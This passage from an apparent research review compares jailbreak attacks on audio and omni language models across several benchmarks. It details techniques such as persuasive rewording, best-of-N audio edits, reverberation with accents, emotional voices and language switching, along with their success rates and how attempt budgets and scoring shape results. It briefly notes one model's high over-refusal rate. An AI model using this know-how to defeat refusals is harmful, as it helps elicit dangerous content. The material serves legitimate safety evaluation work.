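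Their full attack also changes the words. GPT-4 rewrites each request in an emotional style, adding hesitations and expressions of feeling, before the synthesiser reads it out. A small network, trained on other requests, can then choose the style most likely to work. The table shows the results as these parts are added one at a time, with up to three tries per request. The last column is the simple mean across the four models.

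| Attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| With emotional wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 12.1% |
| With emotional wording and a varied voice | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| With the network choosing the style | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% | 26.9% |

Each addition brings between 7 and 8 points on average, so the new wording contributes about as much as the new voice. The last gain can't be clearly attributed to wording or voice, because the network selects the emotion and the emotion also determines the wording. The test used only 50 requests, so small differences between models mean little.

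In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues tried 20 styles on each of six requests to Qwen2-Audio. The most successful style differed from one request to the next, which helps explain why choosing the style matters.

### Accent and reverberation

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested an attack called Multi-AudioJail, which combines accents and languages with acoustic changes. They chose five open models with low attack success rates for plain spoken requests, all built on the Whisper speech recogniser. They scored each condition separately, so no figure combines several attempts. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, without the minimum answer length that Cheng and colleagues required.

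The English-language recordings had two kinds of accent. For natural accents, Roh and colleagues used synthetic voices trained on the English of six countries, including Kenya, Singapore and Australia. For synthetic accents, they had voices trained on another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, read English text. Clean recordings with natural accents succeeded 2.54 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 2.02 per cent for American English. Those with synthetic accents succeeded 11.42 per cent of the time. A Japanese voice reading English may garble the words in ways that no Japanese speaker of English would, and Roh and colleagues suspect artefacts of the synthesis. The natural accents are therefore better evidence of how models treat people with accents.

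The large effects came from reverberation, the overlapping reflections of sound in a space. The most effective version raised the rate from 2.02 to 17.62 per cent for American English, from 2.54 to 35.39 for natural accents and from 11.42 to 34.74 for synthetic accents. The biggest single rise was on MERaLiON, where a Kenyan accent with a different reverberation raised the rate from 4.00 to 61.25 per cent. Accent did almost nothing by itself but seems to have roughly doubled the effect of reverberation. An encoder presumably handles an unfamiliar accent or a poor recording better than both at once.

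These results are hard to reconcile with the modest effect of most edits in Jailbreak-AudioBench. Reverberation raised the success rate on Qwen2-Audio by 21 points for American English, whereas almost every edit that Cheng and colleagues tried on that model lowered it. They did not test reverberation, which may be more disruptive than the edits they tried. Scoring may also explain part of the gap, because Roh and colleagues would count a short reply flagged by Llama Guard 3 as a success, but Cheng and colleagues would not.

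### How much the voice matters by itself

Peng and colleagues ran the widest test of different voices speaking the same words. They varied the gender, accent and synthesiser, and also had six human volunteers read the same 246 plain harmful requests. Averaged over the twelve models, the success rate stayed between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent. The human recordings gave 21.5 per cent and the default synthetic voice 22.1, which is some reassurance about the many studies that use only synthetic speech. They report the volunteers' results only as an average, so any differences between individual speakers are unknown.

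The other studies report stronger effects, but they tested different things.

| Study | Models | What varied | Tries per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 12 | Gender, accent, synthesiser or human speaker | 1 | 21.5–24.5% (default voice 22.1%) |
| Roh and colleagues, clean audio | 5 | Accent | 1 | Natural 2.5%, synthetic 11.4% (American English 2.0%) |
| Roh and colleagues, strongest reverberation on average | 5 | Accent and acoustics | 1 | Natural 35.4%, synthetic 34.7% (American English 17.6%) |
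| Li and colleagues, full attack | 4 | Emotion, age, gender and wording | 3 | 26.9% (plain speech 4.5%) |
| Feng and colleagues, search over voices | 10 | Accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language | 20 | 45.8% (plain speech, one try, 7.1%) |

In the clean recordings with natural accents, as in JALMBench, a different but ordinary accent has very little effect on average. The larger figures all come from tests with an added factor, such as heavy reverberation, new wording, or the option to try several voices. If different voices work on different requests, as the preliminary experiment by Li and colleagues suggests, an attacker who tries several voices can succeed on many requests even when the average success rate for each voice barely changes.

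The clearest conflict is over gender. Li and colleagues report an 8.3-point gap between male and female voices, while Peng and colleagues found almost none (23.5 per cent for the male voice and 23.4 for the female). Qwen2-Audio is the only model in both studies. Li and colleagues found it the least sensitive of their four models to age and gender, and Ultravox the most, so their average depends on models that Peng and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues also used several reference speakers, while Peng and colleagues used one synthetic voice for each gender.

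Averages over the twelve models also hide large shifts that cancel out. A British accent halved the success rate on SALMONN, from 38.6 to 19.1 per cent, but raised it on Spirit LM from 27.2 to 39.8. On Qwen2-Audio, the male and female voices both reached 15.4 per cent, about double the default voice's 7.3, so something other than gender made those two voices more effective. The rate on GPT-4o-Audio stayed between 3.2 and 4.1 per cent throughout. The flat average therefore doesn't show that a particular model is equally vulnerable to all voices, but there is little support for the idea that one kind of voice defeats refusals on every model.

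### Why translated requests are a different test

In JALMBench, changing the language affected the success rate more than changing the voice did. The average rate fell from 22.1 per cent in English to 18.9 in Chinese and 6.5 in Russian, with the seven other languages in between. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to limited training data in those languages, which is plausible because a model that barely understands a language will struggle to give harmful advice in it. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, since reviewers checked 50 requests in each of five languages and found only four oddities, all in Japanese, none of which affected the pronunciation.

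Roh and colleagues found the opposite, with spoken requests succeeding more often in all five other languages than in English. German had the highest success rate, at 12.31 per cent. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models, because the ones Roh and colleagues tested all build on a recogniser that covers about 100 languages. On the two models that both studies tested, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, requests in German and French succeeded more often than requests in English in each study. For Qwen2-Audio, the success rate rose from 7.3 per cent in English to 20.3 per cent in German in JALMBench, and from 1.9 to 9.7 per cent in the tests by Roh and colleagues.

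Both results involve language as well as sound. British and American voices can read the same English sentence, but switching to German changes the words too. The language model may have been trained on fewer refusals in German, which could affect its response whether the request is spoken or typed. Isolating the effect of speech requires comparing spoken German with typed German, as Roh and colleagues did.

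| Language | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% |
| Portuguese, both formats | 6.1–6.3% | 6.1–6.3% |

In Portuguese, text and speech had almost the same success rate, so the increase over English came with translation. In German, translating typed requests changed the success rate only slightly, but speaking them tripled it. The paper's headline claim that audio attacks succeed 3.1 times as often as text attacks is based on the German results. The ratio across all six languages is 1.6, and speech gave no advantage in English.

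Acoustics may not fully explain even the German gap, because the encoder may recognise German less accurately than English and pass on distorted words. Roh and colleagues suggest transcription errors as one possible reason that spoken requests get through.

The same uncertainty applies to the highest figure in the comparison of voices, 45.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues reached it by searching over 20 voices for each request, and the voices could differ in language as well as in accent, emotion or age. Their search over edits to the waveform, also with 20 tries, kept the language fixed and reached 22.3 per cent. Some of the gap may therefore come from translation.

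## Benchmarks that test both families side by side

Three studies have each run attacks from both families on the same models, with the same requests and the same judge. Their figures can be compared within a study but not across studies, because the studies differ in their models, requests, scoring and choice of attacks.

### JALMBench

Peng and colleagues presented JALMBench at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They started with four existing collections of harmful requests and removed duplicates and requests that weren't really harmful, such as one about improving relations between police and the public. They sorted the remaining 246 requests into seven topics of similar size, then used Google's speech synthesiser to convert them to audio in a neutral American voice.

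Ten of the twelve models are open. The two commercial ones are GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Depending on the attack, each request got between one and 600 tries, and it counted as a success if any try worked. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded, averaged over the twelve models, and the same percentage for the models with the highest and lowest success rates for speech.

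| Attack | Typed | Spoken | Lowest spoken rate | Highest spoken rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.0 | 21.5 | 3.3, GPT-4o-Audio | 58.9, LLaMA-Omni |
| PAP | 86.3 | 90.4 | 82.9, GPT-4o-Audio | 95.9, Freeze-Omni |
| ICA | 15.6 | 42.3 | 0.0, three models | 98.4, Freeze-Omni |
| DAN | 33.2 | 22.8 | 0.0, DiVA | 72.4, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| DI | 36.8 | 21.8 | 1.2, DiVA | 39.4, VITA-1.5 |
| AdvWave, black-box | – | 96.2 | 83.3, SpeechGPT | 100.0, LLaMA-Omni |
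| BoN | – | 88.9 | 65.4, GPT-4o-Audio | 99.6, LLaMA-Omni |
| AMSE | – | 54.2 | 5.7, GPT-4o-Audio | 97.6, LLaMA-Omni |
| SSJ | – | 45.4 | 0.8, SpeechGPT | 93.9, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Two models account for the whole gap between typed and spoken plain requests. LLaMA-Omni answered 9.6 per cent of them when typed and 58.9 per cent when spoken, and VITA-1.0 went from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent. The other ten models answered slightly fewer spoken requests than typed ones on average (15.8 against 18.2 per cent). The spoken average across all twelve models is 21.5 per cent here but 22.1 per cent in the comparison of voices, because Peng and colleagues list GLM-4-Voice at 19.5 per cent in one place and 26.4 per cent in another.

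The researchers write that spoken inputs generally succeed more often than typed ones across most models and attacks. Their averages for the four text jailbreaks are more mixed, with PAP and ICA succeeding more often when spoken and DAN and DI less often. The large rise for ICA is hard to interpret. On Freeze-Omni, its success rate was zero when typed and 98.4 per cent when spoken, but that model takes typed input only through its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so the researchers had to put the typed jailbreak there. The two tests therefore differed in more than whether the words were typed or spoken.

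ICA also has the length problem that Chen, Song and colleagues had found in earlier models. Its spoken version succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time with one example of compliance before the request, 18.9 per cent with two and 10.6 per cent with three, when the recordings averaged five and a half minutes. The 42.3 per cent figure counts a request as a success if any of the three versions worked. The attack can also be erratic. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time with one example, 65.9 per cent with two and 0.4 per cent with three.

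Spoken DAN and DI did hardly better than plain speech. For DAN, Peng and colleagues picked one template at random from a collection of more than 1,400, to limit costs. The 22.8 per cent result is fair for that template but is weak evidence about spoken role-play in general. They tested PAP much more thoroughly, with 40 persuasive versions of each request, and it was the only one of the four that worked on every model.

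AMSE's success depended heavily on the model. Its simple edits succeeded on almost all requests to LLaMA-Omni, but on less than 12 per cent of requests to GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DiVA. BoN, which makes more complicated edits and many more of them, succeeded on at least 65 per cent of requests to each of those three models.

AdvWave's 96.2 per cent needs more caution. It comes from the black-box version, which changes only the wording and so arguably belongs in the text-transferred family. Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to guide the rewording, with the same scoring instructions it later used to count successes. An attack tuned on a judge's scores can exploit that judge's mistakes as well as the target model's weaknesses. The human check of the judge found few false positives, so the figure is probably not inflated by much, but the check covered at most 24 AdvWave answers.

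The threshold for success is also fairly generous. An answer rated 4 out of 5 counts as a success, although the scoring instructions define a 4 as prohibited content that does not directly fulfil what the user wanted. The same threshold applies to both families, so it probably affects the absolute rates more than the ranking. Two other judge models agreed closely with GPT-4o about which answers were successes (Krippendorff's alpha 0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement).

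### The mislabelled columns in JALMBench

JALMBench's figures are best taken from its per-model tables, because five headings are wrong in its summary table, which also reports the effect of defences. The summary table lists 54.2 per cent for BoN and 88.9 per cent for SSJ, but the per-model results average 88.9 per cent for BoN and 45.4 per cent for SSJ.

| Attack | Summary table | Average of the twelve models |
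|---|---|---|
| SSJ | 88.9% | 45.4% |
| AMSE | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| BoN | 54.2% | 88.9% |
| DAN | 42.3% | 22.8% |
| ICA | 22.8% | 42.3% |

Other evidence in the paper supports the per-model figures. A separate breakdown of ICA also gives 42.3 per cent, and the discussion of speed lists SSJ among the quick attacks that reach about 40 per cent and BoN among the slow ones that exceed 60 per cent. The rows for defended models are under the same headings, so they presumably need the same correction.

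Each mix-up is confined to one family, so neither changes the family averages. The four text-transferred attacks have a mean success rate of 44.3 per cent, and the four audio-originated ones 71.2 per cent. The audio-originated average is higher on all twelve models.

That consistency matters because some of the models were barely usable, and a jailbreak of such a model is a minor worry. Peng and colleagues gave the models a spoken multiple-choice quiz with four options, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and SALMONN all scored below 10 per cent, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. But the audio-originated attacks also had the higher average on GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and VITA-1.5, the three models that scored above 70 per cent.

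The success rates of the best attacks in each family are much closer than the family averages. PAP succeeded more often than BoN on six of the twelve models and less often on the other six. AdvWave beat PAP on every model except SpeechGPT. The large gap between the averages comes mostly from DAN and DI, which scored about the same as plain speech.

Success rates also varied by topic. Averaged over all models and attacks, requests about hate and harassment succeeded 41 per cent of the time, with the lowest rates for openly hateful requests. A request for a political speech promoting division and violence succeeded 18 per cent of the time, while a request for a fake news article that could cause panic succeeded 67 per cent of the time. A benchmark with more misinformation and less hate speech would therefore report higher success rates for the same attacks and models.

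### *The Alignment Curse*

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks known from text would also work when spoken to omni-models. They used five omni-models and the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a text benchmark that covers ten categories of misuse. They set the models to give the same answer each time, as far as possible, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. The figures below come from the paper's first version (February 2026), which they later revised.

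The text-transferred attacks were PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, read aloud by an OpenAI speech synthesiser. The researchers compared these with four attacks they class as audio-based. Two of them, SSJ and speech editing with Cheng and colleagues' toolbox, also appear in JALMBench, which calls the second AMSE. The other two were the staged conversation and the three short stories that Shen and colleagues had used on ChatGPT's voice mode. The stories work through their wording, so JALMBench's definitions would put them in the text-transferred family.

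The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores for spoken attacks.

| Model | PAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | SSJ | Staged conversation | Speech editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
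| Mean | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Plain requests averaged 0.05 when spoken and 0.04 when typed, so all five models had some working safety training. ReNeLLM averaged 0.45 in speech, and the stories averaged 0.24.

Chen and colleagues conclude that text-transferred attacks often do better than audio ones, but this depends mostly on PAP, which scored highest of any spoken attack on four of the five models. AutoDAN-Turbo's average is about the same as those of SSJ and the staged conversation, and ReNeLLM's is well below them. On InteractiveOmni, all three text-transferred attacks scored lower (0.21 to 0.35) than SSJ and the staged conversation (both above 0.6).

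The two audio-based attacks that work without typed text, speech editing and the stories, were far weaker than PAP or AutoDAN-Turbo.

The ranking of the stronger attacks depends heavily on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues also report success rates by keyword matching, which were 94 or 95 per cent for PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM, SSJ and the staged conversation, and 26 per cent even for plain spoken requests. PAP has no lead over SSJ or the staged conversation on that measure.

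The speech-editing scores look inconsistent. By keyword matching, edited requests succeeded slightly less often than unedited ones (25 against 26 per cent), but their mean StrongREJECT score was more than four times as high. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the mean score exceeds the keyword rate, at 0.16 against 0.15. No answer can score above 1, so some answers that the keyword list counted as refusals must have received credit from StrongREJECT, or else the two figures describe different sets of answers. The researchers may have edited each request in several ways and kept the best score. The discrepancy makes the comparison between speech editing and the other attacks less reliable than the rest of the table.

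### Ten open models with sound as the only input

Feng and colleagues (May 2026) also used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, but allowed no typed input. They tested ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, including several from 2025 and 2026. An open safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, judged each answer with a yes or no. It agreed well with human annotators, though less closely than the judge in JALMBench (a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 against 0.97).

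The text-transferred attacks had one try per request. They used a conventional jailbreak or a role-play, or buried the request among harmless tasks. Their recordings averaged 23 to 26 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for plain requests. The audio attacks were two versions of BoN with 20 tries each, one varying the voice and the other editing the waveform.

The researchers also checked that the altered speech was still intelligible by transcribing it with a speech recogniser, and they regenerated any recording whose transcript had too many errors. The successful jailbreaks are therefore unlikely to come from garbled speech that a model misheard as a harmless question.

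The averages conceal very different results for individual models, shown here as percentages.

| Model | Plain | Conventional jailbreak | Role-play | Acoustic variation | Signal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 7 | 5 | 55 | 62 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 0 | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 4 | 37 | 44 | 3 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 20 | 52 | 60 | 37 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
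| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7 | 9 | 35 | 59 | 34 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2 | 4 | 20 | 53 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 9 | 45 | 24 | 1 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6 | 46 | 75 | 53 | 24 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 74 | 86 | 66 | 40 |
| Mean | 7.1 | 17.6 | 37.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 |

Acoustic variation was the strongest attack on six models, role-play on three (Qwen3-Omni and the two Voxtral models), and signal edits on one (Audio Flamingo 3). With 100 requests per cell, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so some of these orderings could change in a repeat. The leads for role-play on Qwen3-Omni and acoustic variation on Phi-4-multimodal are too large for a repeat to reverse.

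The modest average for conventional jailbreaks comes almost entirely from the Voxtral models. On the other eight models, these jailbreaks succeeded 7 per cent of the time, only about one percentage point more than plain requests. On Audio Flamingo 3, rewording the request in any way lowered the success rate from 22 per cent for plain requests to between 5 and 7 per cent. The rewording may have made the model's refusal training more likely to take effect, or the longer speech may have confused it.

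A low jailbreak success rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. MOSS-Audio-4B looks the most secure of the ten models, but it refused 56 per cent of harmless requests. Voxtral Small, one of the most easily jailbroken, refused 1 per cent. DeSTA2.5-Audio is more plausibly robust, because it was jailbroken less often than most and refused 18 per cent of harmless requests, close to the average.

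Feng and colleagues did not test PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or any other method that develops a text jailbreak over several attempts. They compared simple one-off rewording with a repeated search over sound, so their results don't show how the strongest text-transferred attacks would do on these models.

### Where the rankings conflict

The next table shows the three studies side by side. It uses each study's own division of attacks into the two families, except that Feng and colleagues do not use these families, so their rewording attacks appear as text-transferred. The family means are unweighted, and the middle column uses a different scale from the other two.

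| | Peng and colleagues | *The Alignment Curse*, first version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12, two of them commercial | 5 omni-models, one of them commercial | 10, all open |
| Requests | 246 | 100 | 100 |
| Input | Speech, with typed text for SSJ | Speech, with typed text for SSJ and the staged conversation | Speech only |
| Measure | Success rate, judged by GPT-4o | Mean StrongREJECT score | Success rate, judged by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
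| Plain spoken request | 21.5% | 0.05 | 7.1% |
| Text-transferred attacks | PAP 90.4%, ICA 42.3%, DAN 22.8%, DI 21.8% | PAP 0.70, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.61, ReNeLLM 0.45 | Role-play 37.6%, conventional 17.6%, buried request 16.5% |
| Audio-originated attacks | AdvWave 96.2%, BoN 88.9%, AMSE 54.2%, SSJ 45.4% | SSJ 0.62, staged conversation 0.62, stories 0.24, speech editing 0.23 | Acoustic variation 45.8%, signal edits 22.3% |
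| Text-transferred mean | 44.3% | 0.58 | 23.9% |
| Audio-originated mean | 71.2% | 0.43 | 34.1% |

Audio-originated attacks as a group are clearly stronger than text-transferred ones in JALMBench, but clearly weaker in *The Alignment Curse*. Feng and colleagues' results are closer to JALMBench's on average, but a spoken role-play is the strongest attack on three of their ten models.

The two papers differ less on individual attacks. JALMBench and *The Alignment Curse* have three attacks in common, PAP, SSJ and speech editing, and PAP scores well above the other two in both. Speech editing comes second in JALMBench, with 54.2 per cent to SSJ's 45.4 per cent, but falls far below SSJ in *The Alignment Curse*, with 0.23 to SSJ's 0.62.

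Even that difference disappears on GPT-4o's audio model, the only model tested in both studies. In each, PAP came first, SSJ second and speech editing a distant third. They scored 82.9, 34.6 and 5.7 per cent in JALMBench, and had mean scores of 0.74, 0.58 and 0.08 in *The Alignment Curse*, which tested a version of the model six months newer. JALMBench also found AdvWave and BoN highly effective on this model (91.1 and 65.4 per cent), but *The Alignment Curse* tested neither.

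The results agree less well on Qwen3-Omni, which *The Alignment Curse* and Feng and colleagues both tested with JailbreakBench requests. Speech editing had a mean score of 0.32 in *The Alignment Curse*, but Feng and colleagues' signal edits succeeded on only 1 request in 100, even with 20 tries at each. The pattern reversed for fictional framing, with stories scoring 0.11 in *The Alignment Curse* and role-play reaching a 45 per cent success rate in Feng and colleagues' tests. The edits, stories and scoring all differed, so neither set of results refutes the other. But "edited speech" and "fictional framing" evidently each cover attacks of very different strength, even on one model with the same set of requests.

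### How old the tested models are

Several of the models had newer versions by the time these papers appeared. JALMBench tests Qwen2-Audio, which the Qwen team followed with Qwen2.5-Omni and then Qwen3-Omni, both tested in *The Alignment Curse*. JALMBench also includes both VITA-1.0 and its replacement, VITA-1.5. Google followed Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Spirit LM builds on Llama 2, while LLaMA-Omni and DiVA use newer Llama 3 models. The newest commercial model in the three studies is GPT-4o's audio model of June 2025, so none of them directly tests the voice products of 2026.

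In studies that test both an old and a new version of a model, the newer one isn't consistently safer. VITA-1.5 improved on VITA-1.0 mostly by refusing the easier attempts. It answered 14.6 per cent of plain spoken requests, down from 41.5 per cent, and AMSE's success rate fell from 87.8 to 58.1 per cent. But the success rates of PAP, BoN and AdvWave each fell by less than three points, and those of SSJ, DAN and DI rose slightly.

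In *The Alignment Curse*, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored the same for plain spoken requests, but Qwen3-Omni scored higher for six of the seven spoken attacks, all except the stories. Part of the increase may be because Qwen3-Omni is more capable and writes more specific and convincing harmful answers, rather than because it refuses less.

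## Why the benchmarks disagree, and what each attack costs

JALMBench and *The Alignment Curse* disagree mostly about the average for each family of attacks. That average depends on which attacks the researchers picked, which family each attack is assigned to and how many tries it gets. Recalculating the averages with different choices shows how much each choice contributes to the disagreement.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

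Peng and colleagues gave their eight attacks very different attempt budgets.

| Attack | Family in JALMBench | Most tries per request | What changes between tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Text-transferred | 1 | – |
| DI | Text-transferred | 1 | – |
| ICA | Text-transferred | 3 | Number of examples |
| PAP | Text-transferred | 40 | Persuasive wording |
| SSJ | Audio-originated | 1 | – |
| AMSE | Audio-originated | 18 | The audio edit |
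| AdvWave, black-box | Audio-originated | 30 | Wording, revised after each answer |
| BoN | Audio-originated | 600 | Random mix of audio edits |

The three attacks with 30 or more tries per request each succeeded on at least 88 per cent of requests, and none of the other five reached 55 per cent. The audio-originated attacks had a combined 649 tries per request, compared with 45 for the text-transferred ones.

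If each try works with probability p, regardless of the others, N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 16.5 per cent for AMSE's 18 tries, 33 per cent for PAP's 40 and 99.8 per cent for BoN's 600.

Real tries are not independent, because they all carry the same request. A model that firmly refuses a request in one voice will probably refuse it in another, and some edits are nearly duplicates of each other. The table compares two invented sets of requests, both with an average success rate of 1 per cent per try. Every request in the first set has that rate, while in the second, half the requests succeed 2 per cent of the time and half never succeed.

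| Tries | All requests at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 18 | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 27.7% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

The formula overstates the benefit of extra tries when requests differ in difficulty, and the error grows with the budget.

In JALMBench, ICA with one, two and three examples succeeded against GLM-4-Voice 27.6, 29.7 and 26.0 per cent of the time. At least one of the three versions worked on 42.3 per cent of requests. That figure would have been 62 per cent if the versions had succeeded independently and about 30 per cent if they had all worked on the same requests, so they overlapped a lot but not completely. Most of the other models provide little evidence about overlap, because one version accounted for nearly all the successes or none succeeded at all.

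BoN shows the same thing on a larger scale. This attack, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2025), keeps the words of a request and randomly varies features such as speed, pitch, volume and background sound until a version gets through. Peng and colleagues report that it needed 57.7 tries on average. That average must exclude failed requests, since counting them at 600 tries each would alone push it above 66. If all requests to a given model had been equally difficult, the successful ones would have taken about 185 tries on average. The lower reported figure suggests that many requests got through after a few edits, while others did not get through even after hundreds.

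Feng and colleagues also found that success rises with the number of tries, and that it rises more steeply when the attacker varies the voice than when the attacker edits the waveform. Their averages over ten models suggest that the results of the waveform edits were far from independent. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time. If every request to every model had that chance on each try, 20 independent tries would succeed at least once 77 per cent of the time, but 20 waveform edits did so only 22.3 per cent of the time. Part of that gap could come from differences between the models, and part from edits that failed on the same requests or made a model less likely to comply.

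Allowing more attempts also gives the judge model more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marked one refusal in a thousand as a success, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on 45 per cent of requests after 600 attempts each. JALMBench's human check found few false positives overall, but it included at most 12 BoN successes, so it provides little evidence about the attack most exposed to this error.

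Budgets do not explain the whole gap between the families. SSJ had one try, like DAN and DI, and succeeded about twice as often as they did. PAP had fewer tries than BoN and did slightly better. Much of PAP's success still comes from having 40 variants. It needed 12.7 tries on average, so the first variant cannot have worked on more than about two-thirds of requests. The true share is probably much lower, because it could be that high only if every other success came on the last try.

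The other two studies also have unequal budgets. Feng and colleagues gave their audio attacks 20 tries and their rewording attacks one. Even with one try, role-play came within about eight points of the voice search, so a few different role-plays might well have beaten it.

The revised version of *The Alignment Curse* sets a cap of 20 queries per request "where the attack design permits", and the researchers acknowledge that budgets are hard to equalise across types of attack. ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo each had up to 20 rounds of revision, while PAP used five persuasion techniques and up to five rounds. These attacks search in typed text before the synthesiser reads out the finished prompt, so one spoken query can follow many typed ones. In JALMBench, by contrast, the attacker speaks the PAP variants to the target model until one succeeds.

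### Attacks that fit either family

AdvWave has the highest success rate in JALMBench and raises the audio-originated average more than any other attack. But that result comes from the black-box version, which changes only the words.

The white-box version of AdvWave optimises the sound itself. On the three models where Peng and colleagues tested it, its average success rate was 81.2 per cent, compared with 93.3 for black-box AdvWave, 93.8 for PAP and 88.8 for BoN. So in JALMBench's best evidence on optimised sound, it succeeded less often than spoken persuasion, even though the white-box attacker could use the model's gradients.

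*The Alignment Curse* classes Shen and colleagues' short stories as an audio-based attack, although they work through their wording. This borderline classification favours audio-based attacks. Peng and colleagues cite the study that introduced the stories when they describe DAN, one of their text-transferred attacks.

Moving each of these attacks to the family that matches what the attacker changes has a large effect on the averages.

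| Grouping | Text-transferred mean | Audio-originated mean |
|---|---|---|
| JALMBench, original | 44.3% | 71.2% |
| JALMBench, AdvWave moved | 54.7% | 62.8% |
| *The Alignment Curse*, original | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| *The Alignment Curse*, stories moved | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The gap in JALMBench shrinks from 27 points to 8, and the gap in *The Alignment Curse* almost disappears. These are averages over a few attacks, so neither the new figures nor the old ones are a true ranking. But two debatable labels account for most of the apparent conflict. After the move, the two most successful attacks in JALMBench, AdvWave and PAP, are both text-transferred.

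Other attacks are harder to classify. SSJ and the staged conversation both combine speech with typed instructions. Feng and colleagues' voice search can change the language as well as the speaker, so an attack on sound can also involve translation. It would be more informative to record separately whether each attack changes the words, changes the sound or requires typed text, because where an attack was first published or what the attacker uploads will not settle these cases.

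### Which attacks the researchers chose

Neither set of researchers tested the strongest known attacks from both families. *The Alignment Curse* leaves out AdvWave and BoN, two of the three most successful attacks in JALMBench. The researchers describe AdvWave as a white-box method and test only black-box attacks, but AdvWave also has a black-box version that they could have included. The paper's revision adds Roh and colleagues' Multi-AudioJail but still has no large random search over sound. Its cap of 20 queries would have limited BoN to a thirtieth of the queries it had in JALMBench.

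JALMBench has the opposite weakness. Apart from PAP, its text-transferred attacks are one role-play template, one nested-fiction template and a set of worked examples that is often too long for the models. It omits AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, which develop a separate prompt for each request.

The weak attacks in each study strongly affect how the two attack families compare. Without DAN and DI, JALMBench's text-transferred average rises from 44.3 to 66.4 per cent, only about five points below the audio-originated average. Without speech editing and the stories, the audio-based average in *The Alignment Curse* rises from 0.43 to 0.62, above the text-transferred average of 0.58. Dropping the weakest attacks after seeing the results would be a bad way to run a benchmark, but these recalculations show that a family average reflects which weak attacks the researchers included as much as what a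 capable attacker could do.

An attacker can choose the best attack available, so comparing the best attack in each family would be more relevant to security than comparing averages. On that comparison, the studies provide little evidence that either family has a large advantage. In JALMBench, PAP and BoN are less than two points apart, although BoN gets 15 times as many tries. In *The Alignment Curse*, PAP leads SSJ and the staged conversation by 0.08, and both of those need typed text.

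### Different models and different scores

Speech editing beat SSJ in JALMBench but finished far behind it in *The Alignment Curse*, a disagreement that the family averages hide. The results differ because of the models tested. Many of JALMBench's models already have weak refusals, and simple edits work well on them. In *The Alignment Curse*, all five models refused most plain requests.

Four JALMBench models answered fewer than 10 per cent of plain spoken harmful requests: GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA. On those four, the average success rate was 15.2 per cent for speech editing and 55.4 per cent for SSJ, the same order as in *The Alignment Curse*. BoN still averaged 83.4 per cent and PAP 86.9 per cent. Simple edits therefore seem to threaten mainly poorly protected models, while persuasion and a long search over edits can defeat stronger refusals.

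JALMBench's overall ranking still holds on these four models, where the audio-originated average is 24 points higher than the text-transferred one. But counting AdvWave as text-transferred brings the averages to 49 and 51 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful with only four models.

The effect of scoring is harder to isolate. JALMBench passes adequate and detailed answers alike, while StrongREJECT gives detailed answers higher scores. JALMBench is therefore more favorable than StrongREJECT to an attack that elicits many thin answers rather than a few full ones. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN often agreed to help and then stopped. They suggest that a longer conversation might have produced more. If so, single-turn tests understate the danger of attacks that only get a model to agree.

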